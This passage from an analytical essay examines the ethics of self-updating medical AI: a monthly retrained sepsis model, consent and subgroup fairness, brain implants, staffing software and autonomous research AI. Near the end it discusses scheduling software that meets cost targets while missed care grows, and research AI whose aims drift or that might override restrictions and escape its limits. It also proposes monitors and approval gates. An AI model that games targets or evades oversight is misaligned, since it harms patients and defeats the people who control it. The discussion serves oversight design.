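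Steps 4 and 6 are often about different people. A patient treated in month one contributes to knowledge by supplying a record for the next retraining, at little risk because the retraining can't affect care they have already had. A patient in month two bears the risk of the new version, but as part of what is meant to be care, since the hospitals chose that version because they expected it to serve patients at least as well. The argument is strongest when the same person contributes to knowledge and bears the risk, for example when staff take extra blood from a patient solely to label training data.

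The sepsis model is also a borderline case on Sparrow and colleagues' account. They accept that "quality improvement" describes a system more plausibly when it learns from one site's patients to improve care at that site. They still resist the label because the learning carries risk and changes the relationship between patients and those who treat them.

### What would follow for ethics boards

If the argument is right, an ethics board would have to review the use of the sepsis model, and patients would normally have to give written consent. Sparrow and colleagues accept that this could make some systems too expensive to use. A board could reduce this expense by waiving consent, accepting spoken consent or treating consent to care as covering the learning too. Sparrow and colleagues think boards will have to decide case by case until there is more experience with such systems.

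They also suggest letting only some devices learn, under research rules, and passing the results on to the others. One hospital in the group could retrain the model monthly with a board's approval while the rest received a locked version twice a year. Most patients would then get a version backed by months of evidence. But the model would learn only from one hospital's patients, who may differ from patients elsewhere, and regulators would still have to decide how to approve each new locked version.

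### Critics, and comparisons with other kinds of learning

The article drew published commentaries. Aquino and Carter (2024), in *Adaptive Medical Machine Learning Models Should Not Be Classified as Perpetual Research*, reject the classification but agree that these models need new regulation. *Adaptive Machine Learning as Research* (2024) questions whether the proposed remedy suits the problem. There is reason to doubt that it does, since an ethics board reviews a plan and a consent form, and neither would show that a model's eighth version misses more patients than its seventh. An admission test might show this.

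According to Mitchell's *How Should We Regulate Adaptive Machine Learning Systems In Medicine* (2024), Anthony Weiss, chief medical officer of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, would treat the system as a trainee under supervision. Weiss points out that people and machines are both fallible and biased, and keep adapting. The comparison also casts doubt on step 4, because trainee doctors learn from current patients for the benefit of future ones, and nobody calls the current patients research subjects.

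Comparing a learning medical system to a trainee doctor supports close supervision and a gradual start for each new version. But a supervisor can ask a trainee for reasons and give them harder work as they improve. A trainee's mistake also affects only the patients they see, whereas a bad update reaches every ward overnight. Nor does the comparison show that supervisors could keep up with a model that changes faster than they can learn how it behaves.

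Quality improvement means using data to make immediate improvements in a particular place, and it often needs no research review. Monthly retraining on the hospitals' own patients fits that description fairly well. The fit is imperfect because a team that introduces a new handwashing routine knows what it has changed, while retraining alters the model in ways nobody chose. Retraining does not fit at all if the hospitals sell the retrained model to others, because the aim is then no longer local.

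A learning health system is a health service that treats learning from its patients as a normal part of care. *An ethics framework for a learning health care system* (Faden, Kass and colleagues, 2013) proposes setting the level of oversight by an activity's risks and benefits, whether it is called research or practice. It describes a programme that saved thousands of lives by preventing bloodstream infections in intensive care. Worries about research oversight almost halted the programme's expansion, yet few people raised ethical concerns about the roughly 30,000 Americans who died of such infections each year. Refusing to learn can also harm patients. If a sepsis model were locked against updates and missed more cases as its patients changed, no board would review the harm.

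However, the infection programme spread precautions that clinicians already had good reason to trust, whereas each retrained model is new. Sparrow and colleagues reply that some activities in a learning health system still need something like a research protocol, especially if they burden patients. They add that relabelling an activity does not help patients whose care gets worse after an update.

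Piasecki and Dranseika, in *Learning to Regulate Learning Healthcare Systems*, deny that these systems erase the line between research and practice. They compare much of what the systems do to public health surveillance and would apply the same ethical principles to it. The comparison fits counting the sepsis cases that the model misses, since counting changes nobody's treatment, but it doesn't cover retraining the model, which does change treatment.

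The hospitals can treat counting missed cases as surveillance, retraining for their own wards as quality improvement that needs independent approval, and any extra tests or sale of the model as research. Managers may choose whichever label requires the least paperwork, so somebody outside the project should assign it.

### What two patients could truthfully be told

Suppose a hospital admits one patient in month one and another at the start of month eight. The model retrains seven times in between, and staff take about a month to review each month's charts.

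| Patient's question | Answer in month one | Answer in month eight |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the version that reviewers approved? | Yes | No, it has changed seven times since then |
| How often does it miss sepsis? | In about 12 of 100 cases, according to tests on past patients | We have tested this version on past patients, but the latest results from our wards are for a version two updates older |
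| Does it work as well for people like me? | We have test results for the larger groups only | We have six months of results for your group, but they come from six different versions |
| Will it learn from my record? | Yes, and we can't tell you what later versions will be like | Yes, and we can't tell you what later versions will be like |

A patient who joins the programme later has more evidence about the programme as a whole than an earlier patient did, but less about the version of the model that will score them. A consent form written in month one would be out of date by month eight, even if the model had improved.

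It isn't obvious that either patient has to consent. Hatherley and Sparrow note that clinicians don't usually have to tell patients which technologies informed their advice, so a model that only advises may not affect consent. They think standard information may be insufficient when a learning system helps to deliver treatment, as in robotic surgery, because a patient who returns later or goes to another hospital may face different risks from what looks like the same system. The sepsis software flags patients for clinicians and can also hold or cancel an order for antibiotics, so it both advises and helps to deliver treatment.

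Signed consent would be a poor safeguard here. Many patients with sepsis are too ill or confused to weigh a model's error rate, and the model has to start scoring patients before anyone knows whether they have sepsis. The hospitals could instead give everyone a short notice on admission. It would explain that a program looks for signs of sepsis, that the program changes every month and can be wrong, and that clinicians make the decisions. It would also tell patients how to refuse to have their records used for training. The hospitals could publish each version's results for anyone who wants the details.

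Some bioethicists would reduce formal consent further. Applied Clinical Trials describes a commentary that would allow a streamlined consent process in a mature learning health system for some studies that randomly assign patients to treatments already in wide use. A trial comparing this month's sepsis model with last month's would resemble such a study, except that nobody has used the newer model before.

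Telling patients about a risk doesn't make the risk acceptable. Spector-Bagdady and London (2025), in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, warn against letting disclosure replace the duties to benefit patients and treat them justly. Nancy Kass and Ruth Faden similarly argue that research ethics has reduced respect for patients almost entirely to informed consent. According to *Genomic testing in healthcare*, they would also show respect by involving patients in decisions about learning, being open about the learning, and putting what the system learns into practice. If the model has become worse for patients over 80, the hospitals have to fix it as well as tell those patients.

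### Refusing to contribute data, or to be scored by an update

If a patient asks, hospitals can and should leave their record out of the next retraining, without making their care any worse. A refusal that comes after retraining is harder to honour because, if each version starts from the previous version's weights, the record may still influence later versions even after staff delete it. Hospitals should therefore tell patients in advance how long they have to refuse.

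Refusals also affect other people. If 30% of a group with 20 sepsis cases a month refused, only 14 of those cases would be available for retraining, and the model might serve the group less well. Yamamoto, Ibuki and Nakazawa (2024), in *The Fine Balance Between Complete Data Integrity in Medical Adaptive Machine Learning*, present complete data and the protection of participants as aims that need balancing. One compromise is to let patients refuse the use of their data for training while staff still count the sepsis cases the model misses among them. Without that count, the hospitals couldn't tell whether the model was failing the people who had refused.

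A patient who doesn't want the updated version to score them has two alternatives. The hospitals keep a copy of the original version and could run it for that patient, but staff would have to remember which version had produced which flag, and the original may no longer suit current patients. Nurses could instead use the vital-signs checklist, which finds 70% of sepsis cases. If the model still finds 88%, choosing the checklist raises the chance that a patient's sepsis, if they develop it, is missed from 12% to 30%. A patient may reasonably accept that after hearing the numbers. A right to choose among all eight versions would be unworkable, and patients don't have a comparable right to choose which reference book their doctor consults.

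### When the average improves and one group does worse

Suppose the month's 400 sepsis cases include 50 from a smaller patient group, and large enough tests show that the latest update would have these effects:

| Patients | Cases a month | Old version flags | New version flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 350 | 308 (88%) | 320 (91.4%) |
| Smaller group | 50 | 44 (88%) | 42 (84%) |
| All | 400 | 352 (88%) | 362 (90.5%) |

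The new version finds ten more cases a month overall, but missed cases in the smaller group rise from six to eight. The update stays within the hospitals' written limits because the gap between the groups is 7.4 points, and the smaller group is still above 80% and has lost less than the five points that would fail the gate. A second update with the same effect would widen the gap to almost 15 points.

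Sparrow and colleagues argue that people can volunteer for research that won't benefit them, but that it is hard to justify asking them to accept risks and burdens for research that will probably make care worse for people like them. That would treat them merely as a means to other people's benefit. A model trained on everybody may suit only the largest group, so Sparrow and colleagues see this objection as a severe limit on collective learning, in which many sites train a shared model.

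Training a separate model at each site can also be unfair to patients. Hatherley and Sparrow warn that one site's copy might stop improving while others continue, leaving its patients with a model that is in effect obsolete. The objection that patients are being used merely as means is strongest when hospitals know that an update will leave a group of patients worse off and release it anyway. It is weaker if they test each update on every group and reject any that would do this, although the tests will miss some cases.

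In this example, the hospitals can avoid the loss by using the new version for the larger group and keeping the old one for the smaller. They would then find 320 + 44 = 364 cases, two more than with the new version alone. They would have to monitor two versions and know which group each patient belongs to. Grouping patients by age is easy, but grouping them by ethnicity may be unlawful or offensive. Still, anyone who proposes a trade between groups should first have to show that no such alternative exists.

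If the trade is unavoidable, it matters how well each group was doing before. Many people would accept a four-point loss for a group that started at 95% while the others were at 88%. A group that started at 84% has a much stronger claim to protection.

The engineers who choose a system's training score also decide how to weigh one patient group against another, even if nobody discusses it. A score that counts every missed case equally favours the larger group, giving it seven times the weight of the smaller one. Neither the engineers nor a manufacturer that profits from a better average should make this decision alone. Individual consent can't settle it either, because one patient's agreement doesn't entitle the hospitals to impose a loss on another.

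The sepsis committee is better placed to make the decision, provided that patients from the affected group sit on it and can block the update. The committee should publish its reasons and set a date to review the decision. Evans, Canning and Bullock (2025) argue in *Patient Roles and Patient Knowledge in Learning Health Systems* that patients need support to take part across repeated cycles of data collection and analysis. A single consultation before the model goes into use would not meet that standard, because nobody knows at that stage which group a later update will disadvantage.

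### The responsibility gap

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". People normally hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if that person could foresee its behaviour and control it. A learning machine's behaviour depends on what it encounters after it leaves its maker, so the maker and the operator may both be unable to predict it. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or face harms for which nobody can be held responsible in the usual sense. Chen and Verghese (2020) raise a similar worry about medicine in *Planning for the Known Unknown*, asking who can be legally responsible for a clinical decision if nobody can examine how an adapting model reached its result.

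One reply is that responsibility doesn't require anyone to predict the particular error. Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that automated systems such as self-driving cars act under the supervision of people who can stop or update them, and that these people remain responsible. Chen and Verghese's own description of unintended consequences as a "known unknown" supports this, because it means that developers know such consequences will occur but not what form they will take. A hospital that knows a retrained model may get worse can fairly be blamed for not checking.

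In 2015, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a senior person accept responsibility in advance for whatever a military robot does. For the sepsis model, this person could be the sepsis lead, who already has the authority to stop it. Patients would then know who must answer to them. But agreeing to take the blame for a harm that nobody could have prevented doesn't make a person guilty of it, and managers who refused to pay for chart reviews can use the volunteer as a scapegoat.

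Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that technology creates no responsibility gap, because there are several ways to hold someone responsible. People can demand an explanation or a change in conduct even when blame would be out of place.

These replies work better for some failures than for others. In the table, alarms go to the sepsis lead and flags go to a clinician.

| What happened | Developer | Hospital | Clinician |
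|---|---|---|---|
| The alarm missed a slow decline because the software reset its baseline at every update | Responsible if this was the standard setting | Responsible if it chose the setting or never tested the alarm | Not responsible for trusting a model that nobody had questioned |
| The alarm sounded and the lead left the model running | Partly responsible if its monitor produced mostly false alarms | Responsible, including managers who gave the lead too little time | Not responsible unless someone had passed on the warning |
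| The model flagged a patient and the clinician ignored the flag | Partly responsible if needless flags were far more common than it had claimed | Partly responsible if it knew that staff ignored most flags | Responsible if the patient's condition called for action |
| An update missed a kind of patient that no reasonable test or alarm would have covered | Not at fault, but must help to find the cause | Not at fault, but owes the patient an explanation and help | Not at fault unless the signs were obvious without the model |

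Only the last row resembles Matthias's gap. The law could still provide compensation in that case without finding anyone at fault, but a family may also want to know who was to blame, and the truthful answer may be nobody. If the same failure happened again, it would belong in a different row, because the hospitals would have had a chance to add a test case for it.

Clinicians are in the most awkward position. *From Sentiment to Signal* points out that they remain accountable if they follow a wrong recommendation and may also be questioned if they override a correct warning. Updates make this worse. *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI* (2025) cites evidence that an update can disrupt users' understanding of a system, so that people and the system suddenly perform worse together. If the hospitals release a version that is less sensitive in patients over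 80 and don't tell the wards, a doctor who is reassured by the absence of a flag makes a mistake that the hospitals helped to cause. A fair inquiry would start with what the doctor knew about that version and could see of the patient at the time.

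## Brain implants, staffing software and automated laboratories

A clinician can overrule the sepsis model before its score affects a patient. That protection is weaker with implants that stimulate or read the brain, software that decides how many nurses work a shift, and AI that plans and runs its own biological research. The same questions apply to all three: what the system is for, which limit it must stay within, how a change it made to itself could breach that limit, what a monitor would detect, and who should act.

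### What an adaptive brain stimulator adjusts

Deep brain stimulation treats Parkinson's disease with electrodes that send current into brain areas involved in movement. A conventional stimulator runs at a fixed setting all day. An adaptive one measures brain activity and adjusts the current in response. As of April 2026, the FDA had approved adaptive deep brain stimulation only for Parkinson's, according to *Translational prospectives for deep brain stimulation and low-intensity focused ultrasound neuromodulation*.

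Most of these devices track beta activity, a rhythm of 13 to 30 cycles a second that tends to be strong when a patient is slow and stiff. Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, describe a mode with two thresholds. For a patient whose beta activity ranges from 10 to 30 units, it would work like this:

1. Clinicians find the lowest current that helps and the highest that the patient tolerates. The device has to stay between them.
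2. They set one threshold a fifth of the way up the patient's beta range, at 14, and the other a fifth of the way down from the top, at 26.
3. When beta activity is above 26, the device raises the current over several minutes. When it is below 14, the device lowers the current. In between, it changes nothing.

The device doesn't learn from any of this. Its current varies, but the rule that sets the current stays the same until a clinician changes it. An adaptive stimulator is therefore a locked model, like a thermostat.

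Koeglsperger and colleagues warn that heartbeats and movement can contaminate the signal and trigger stimulation the patient doesn't need. Beta activity also shifts with medication and as the disease progresses, so clinicians have to review the thresholds periodically. A monitor could track how long the current stays at its maximum each day. If that time rises from three hours to fifteen, a neurologist should check for a false signal before concluding that the disease has progressed.

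A stimulator that changed its own thresholds would be self-modifying. Koeglsperger and colleagues list automated tuning among the aims of future research, and *Transformer-based long-term predictor of subthalamic beta activity in Parkinson's disease* works towards forecasting beta activity, using recordings from four patients. A device that tuned itself to keep beta activity low might use more current than the patient needs while staying within the permitted range. Its records would show it meeting its target but would not show any harm to the patient's mood, because beta activity has only a limited and inconsistent relationship with mood.

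### A speech implant that retrains itself

Some implants do learn. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man paralysed by amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which has also severely impaired his speech. Electrodes record his brain activity when he tries to speak, and a program turns it into words on a screen. He used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researchers present, averaging 56 words a minute.

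His brain signals shift slowly, so the program retrains itself as he talks:

1. After five or six new sentences, it creates an adjustment for that day.
2. It assigns each new sentence at random, with a 67% chance of use in training and a 33% chance of use in testing.
3. It trains on a mixture of that day's sentences and sentences from three earlier days.
4. It keeps the new version only if performance on the test sentences improves.

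The last step is an admission test, but it is weak early in the day because only about two of the first six sentences go into testing. The program can also repeat steps 3 and 4 up to 50 times in a session, so a version has many chances to pass by luck. Card and colleagues still saw no decline. In tests with prompted sentences, the final decoder got 99.2% of words right. Everyday conversation was harder. The man rated 53.3% of 183,060 sentences as correct at once and corrected another 12.9%. These results come from one person, so they don't show how well the method would work for others.

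The limit for this system is that it must not make the user appear to say something they did not mean. The program favours likely sequences of words, so its mistakes can read like sensible sentences. If it turned "I do not want the operation" into "I do want the operation", an accuracy score would count only one wrong word in six. Retraining could make such errors more common even as average accuracy rose.

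The user's ratings are the best monitor available because only he knows what he meant to say, but he also gets tired. The clinic could also ask him to try a short list of protected sentences once a week, including refusals, names and numbers. If the results got worse, engineers would restore an earlier version. An outside test like this is even more important for systems that learn without confirmed answers, such as the cursor control in Wilson, Stein and colleagues (2025), *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces*.

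### A change of mood that the patient welcomes

A user can usually recognise a wrong sentence, but a change of mood or personality is harder to judge because the person judging it may have changed too.

Studies disagree about how often brain stimulation has this effect. *Complications and Ethical Challenges in Neurosurgery for Psychiatric Disorders* describes personality changes as uncommon and typically mild, temporary and manageable. In *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation*, 49 patients with Parkinson's disease and their care partners rated the traits the patients most feared losing, and the ratings went up after treatment.

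*Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy* reports less favourable results. Looking back, 11 of 17 patients with stimulators thought they had become more neurotic, and 14 of 17 close relatives thought the same of the patients. Eleven of the patients also reported becoming less conscientious, but so did ten of 15 patients who had a medication pump instead. The disease, or something else the two groups shared, may therefore explain part of the change.

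There is even less evidence about devices that respond to brain activity. Haag, Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical gaps in closed-loop neurotechnology*, reviewed 66 clinical studies of such devices and found none that evaluated effects on patients' identity. Four papers reported suicidal thoughts or behaviour among participants. Most of those affected had a history of depression, and one trial found no significant difference between treated and untreated groups. These reports don't show that stimulation was the cause, but they are reason enough to monitor patients' mood.

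One much-discussed patient, a 62-year-old man with Parkinson's disease, was receiving conventional stimulation when he developed a lasting manic state that medication couldn't control. His doctors judged him unable to give informed consent while the device was on. The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer suggested that he might have wanted to keep it on because he felt more himself that way. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* objects that this is her interpretation, not his testimony.

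According to *Deep Brain Stimulation*, one definition of autonomy is that a person identifies with their desires. By that definition, a patient who becomes calmer or bolder after stimulation and approves of the change may be acting autonomously, but the stimulation could also have caused the approval. Patients may also find it hard to tell which traits are their own and which come from the illness, which *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* calls "self-implant ambiguity".

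Even measuring ordinary symptoms doesn't settle what counts as an improvement. *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025) reports a trial that enrolled 68 people already doing well on conventional stimulation. The goal was for them to lose less than two hours of good movement a day, a threshold the researchers chose only afterwards. In the two adaptive modes, 91% and 79% of participants met this goal. Koeglsperger and colleagues point out that about 45% of patients preferred adaptive stimulation despite having fewer good hours with it. They may have valued steadier days or a sense of control, which the diaries didn't measure. They also knew when they had switched from conventional to adaptive stimulation, so expectation may have influenced their preference.

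The study of 49 patients suggests a practical way to monitor devices that learn. Before a clinician turns the device on, the patient names the traits they most want to keep and a relative who may raise concerns. Both rate those traits before treatment and every month afterwards, and the clinic compares each month's ratings with the first ones so that it notices even a slow decline. A dated record of the device's changes to itself would help show whether the decline began with one of them.

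Such an alarm should lead to a conversation, not to an automatic change in stimulation. A patient who can weigh the matter should decide, even if relatives preferred the earlier personality. If mania or severe depression has removed that ability, clinicians have to deal with the immediate danger first, and can then look for a setting at which the patient can take part in the decision.

### The privacy cost of watching a brain

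Brain recordings could in theory reveal a person's emotions, preferences or unconscious biases, according to *Closed-loop neuromodulation*. Only six of the 66 studies in the review by Haag and colleagues specifically addressed patients' privacy. In one of them, Ferleger and colleagues noted that a fully implanted device exposes less data because it processes data internally, but can record and analyse less.

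The speech system in the study by Card and colleagues has a privacy mode that stops it from recording data. This protects intimate conversations, but nobody can check afterwards how well the system worked during them. If the system failed mainly during such conversations, the remaining records would make it look better than it was.

One compromise is to store counts and discard the content. With the user's permission, the speech system could keep the number of sentences and corrections but not the words. A stimulator could likewise keep the daily hours at each level of current but not the brain signal. The counts would show that something had changed, but not why. The user could then choose a few sentences to share with the engineers.

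### Why switching off can be the wrong response

In *Retrospective Multicenter Analysis of Withdrawal Syndrome in Parkinson's Disease Patients*, Ömercikoğlu Özden, Durmaz Çelik and colleagues (2026) examined the records of 210 patients with brain stimulators. The battery had shut down in 28, and three of those patients needed intensive care. In severe withdrawal, patients become extremely rigid, struggle to swallow and may develop a high fever. Medication often fails, and the most effective treatment is to restore stimulation quickly.

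The researchers call severe withdrawal rare, at 1.4% of all 210 patients, but most of those patients never lost stimulation. Among the 28 who did, the rate was 11%, though with so few patients the true rate could plausibly be between 2% and 28%. The study excluded deliberate switch-offs, so the risk of a planned, supervised stop could differ.

An adaptive stimulator should therefore fall back to conventional stimulation at a setting that clinicians have already tested on that patient. Koeglsperger and colleagues likewise recommend conventional stimulation as the default when there is no reliable brain signal. The device should be able to switch without an appointment. The clinician would be responsible for the permitted range, and the manufacturer for anything the device learned within it.

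Turning off the speech implant would take away most of the man's conversation, though it wouldn't endanger his life. His alternatives, a head-controlled mouse and people skilled at interpreting his speech, allowed fewer than seven words a minute. Restoring an old version might not fully help, because his brain signals have shifted since it was in use. He would probably have to say some prompted sentences first so that the old version could adjust, and the system already lets him do up to 20 at the start of a day.

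### Staffing software that meets its target

Staffing software is meant to put enough nurses on each shift at a cost the hospital can afford. Patients must still get the care they need, but hospitals measure cost much more completely than care. In a nursing journal editorial, *A Ratio Cannot See a Machine*, Park and Newbold (2026) argue that software could therefore meet a cost target while causing harm that does not show up in the recorded indicators. Their argument is conceptual, and they present it as hypotheses about risks that nobody has yet observed in nursing at scale.

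One example is a scheduling system set to cut evening labour costs while keeping recorded indicators within range. It might succeed and still harm patients whose decline didn't show up in the indicators in time.

Retraining could make this worse. Suppose the hospitals' scheduling software tries five nurses instead of six on an evening ward. Each nurse has time to take 20 sets of vital signs, so the ward now takes 100 sets instead of 120. If one set in 20 reveals a patient who is getting worse, staff record five such patients instead of six. The figures improve even though the patients are just as ill. When the software retrains on those figures, it learns to treat five nurses as enough, and next month it may try four.

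Park and Newbold also point out that a ratio of one nurse to four patients limits how far a mistake can spread. A tired nurse's lapse affects four people, and a colleague may catch it, but a mistake by scheduling software can affect every ward it serves on the same evening.

Compliance records can hide a nursing shortage even when no AI is involved. Park and Newbold cite a survey of 122 British hospitals in which 81.9% of wards met the recommended daytime ratio of nurses to beds. Overall, the hospitals were still 4,128 hours (about 12%) short of the 35,698 hours of direct nursing that patients needed.

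A monitor would have to measure the care that nurses leave undone, such as late observations and missed pain checks. If measured workload falls while missed care stays the same or rises, the software may have removed work that patients needed. Park and Newbold recommend timing nurses' tasks before the software is introduced, because nobody can reconstruct that baseline later. They also recommend keeping a register of what each system optimises and who approved it. A senior nurse who can add staff the same evening should act on alarms. Device regulators may offer little help, because much scheduling software is not regulated as a medical device.

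There are good reasons to doubt the problem will be large. Linda Aiken, a prominent researcher on nurse staffing, said in 2018 that every new health technology so far had increased the need for nurses. Park and Newbold reply that those technologies needed someone to operate them, whereas newer software can act without approval at each step. They accept that most clinical AI is still narrow and supervised, and that it may detect a patient's decline earlier than a busy nurse could. They say they would be proved wrong if staffing levels predicted patients' outcomes equally well in units with a lot of AI and in units with little, because the old measures would then still work.

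Using cost as a measure has caused documented harm in care allocation. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Science* on a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help. The program predicted each patient's future costs as a stand-in for illness. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers calculated that removing this disparity would raise the share of chosen patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

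The program predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a monitor that compared predicted with actual costs would have detected no problem. The fault was in the goal people chose, not in a change the program made to itself, but retraining on newer cost data would have kept the fault.

### AI that chooses what to investigate

AI systems that plan and run biological research are meant to find treatments and other useful knowledge faster, while people decide what the systems investigate. Resnik, Hosseini and Hauswald (2026) worry in *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values* that future systems will form research aims that nobody approved. Pursuing those aims might waste money or produce knowledge that threatens people or the environment.

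The systems they describe had not reached that point. A research team gave Google's AI co-scientist a question about gene transfer between bacteria, and in two days it proposed an answer that matched the one the team had confirmed but not yet published. Automated laboratories worked under considerable supervision and followed protocols that people had written.

A system's aims could also change without a clear decision to change them. Suppose a system has to find out why an antibiotic fails in some sepsis patients. After each experiment, it writes itself a note about what gave clear results, then plans more experiments of that kind. At first, 90 of every 100 experiments serve the approved question. A few months later, only 40 do, and the rest pursue a side question that produces tidier data. This shift could happen even if each experiment is permitted individually.

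A monitor could detect this by tracking the share of experiments that can be linked to an approved question. Someone other than the system has to assign those links. Judging whether a new aim is dangerous is much harder. Research intended to protect people can also produce knowledge that helps someone harm them, and a record of experiments doesn't show how others will use the results.

Resnik and colleagues want scientists to review AI-generated questions before work begins and to review results before publication. They don't think built-in ethical rules are enough, because rules can't cover every new situation, training data may reflect developers' biases, and a capable system might learn to override its restrictions. Other AI systems could help with the review, but they might reinforce each other's mistakes.

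A laboratory could let the system propose any aim but block orders for materials and equipment bookings until a named scientist and a biosafety committee approve. Ordering software outside the system's control would enforce this. Reviewers also need enough time to assess each aim properly. At half an hour each, 200 aims a week would take 100 hours. The committee could reduce that by approving a range of low-risk questions in advance and reviewing only proposals outside it.

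Resnik and colleagues also favour keeping AI from becoming fully autonomous, and they discuss three objections. Limits could deprive society of new medicines, foods or sources of energy. Companies and governments might ignore the limits for profit or power. And a system that can rewrite its software may escape the limits before anyone notices. The first objection is weaker against an approval step than against a ban, because approval only delays a good proposal. The second is more serious, because one laboratory's committee can't bind another. Resnik and colleagues also point out that people who work with a reliable system tend to stop checking it, which is a problem for approval itself.

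### Comparing the cases

| System | Can a monitor measure the deviation? | Do people dispute the limit? | Is stopping dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive stimulator | Partly. Movement is measurable, but personality depends on who rates it | Yes, if the patient welcomes a change that others regret | Yes, sometimes life-threatening |
| Speech implant | Yes, with the user's help | Rarely, since the words should be the user's own | Not to life, but the user loses most of his speech |
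| Staffing software | Cost is easy to measure, missed care only if staff record it | Partly, because people disagree about how much care is enough | Not if managers can take over the rota |
| Research AI | Unapproved experiments are measurable, the danger of an aim is not | Often, when the same research could help or harm | Usually not, once staff have made running experiments safe |

The more dangerous it is to stop a system, the more evidence an alarm needs. When an adaptive stimulator is returned to a fixed setting, the average patient loses at most about an hour of good movement a day, so a doubtful signal is enough to justify the change. Turning the stimulator off completely requires far stronger evidence and a clinician at hand. A laboratory can usually pause a research system on weak evidence, though repeated pauses would delay useful work.

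While people dispute the limit, a laboratory can put a contested research aim on hold, but a stimulator keeps acting on the brain and may keep changing the patient, whose opinion counts most. The patient and clinician should therefore agree beforehand which setting the device will use until they reach a decision.
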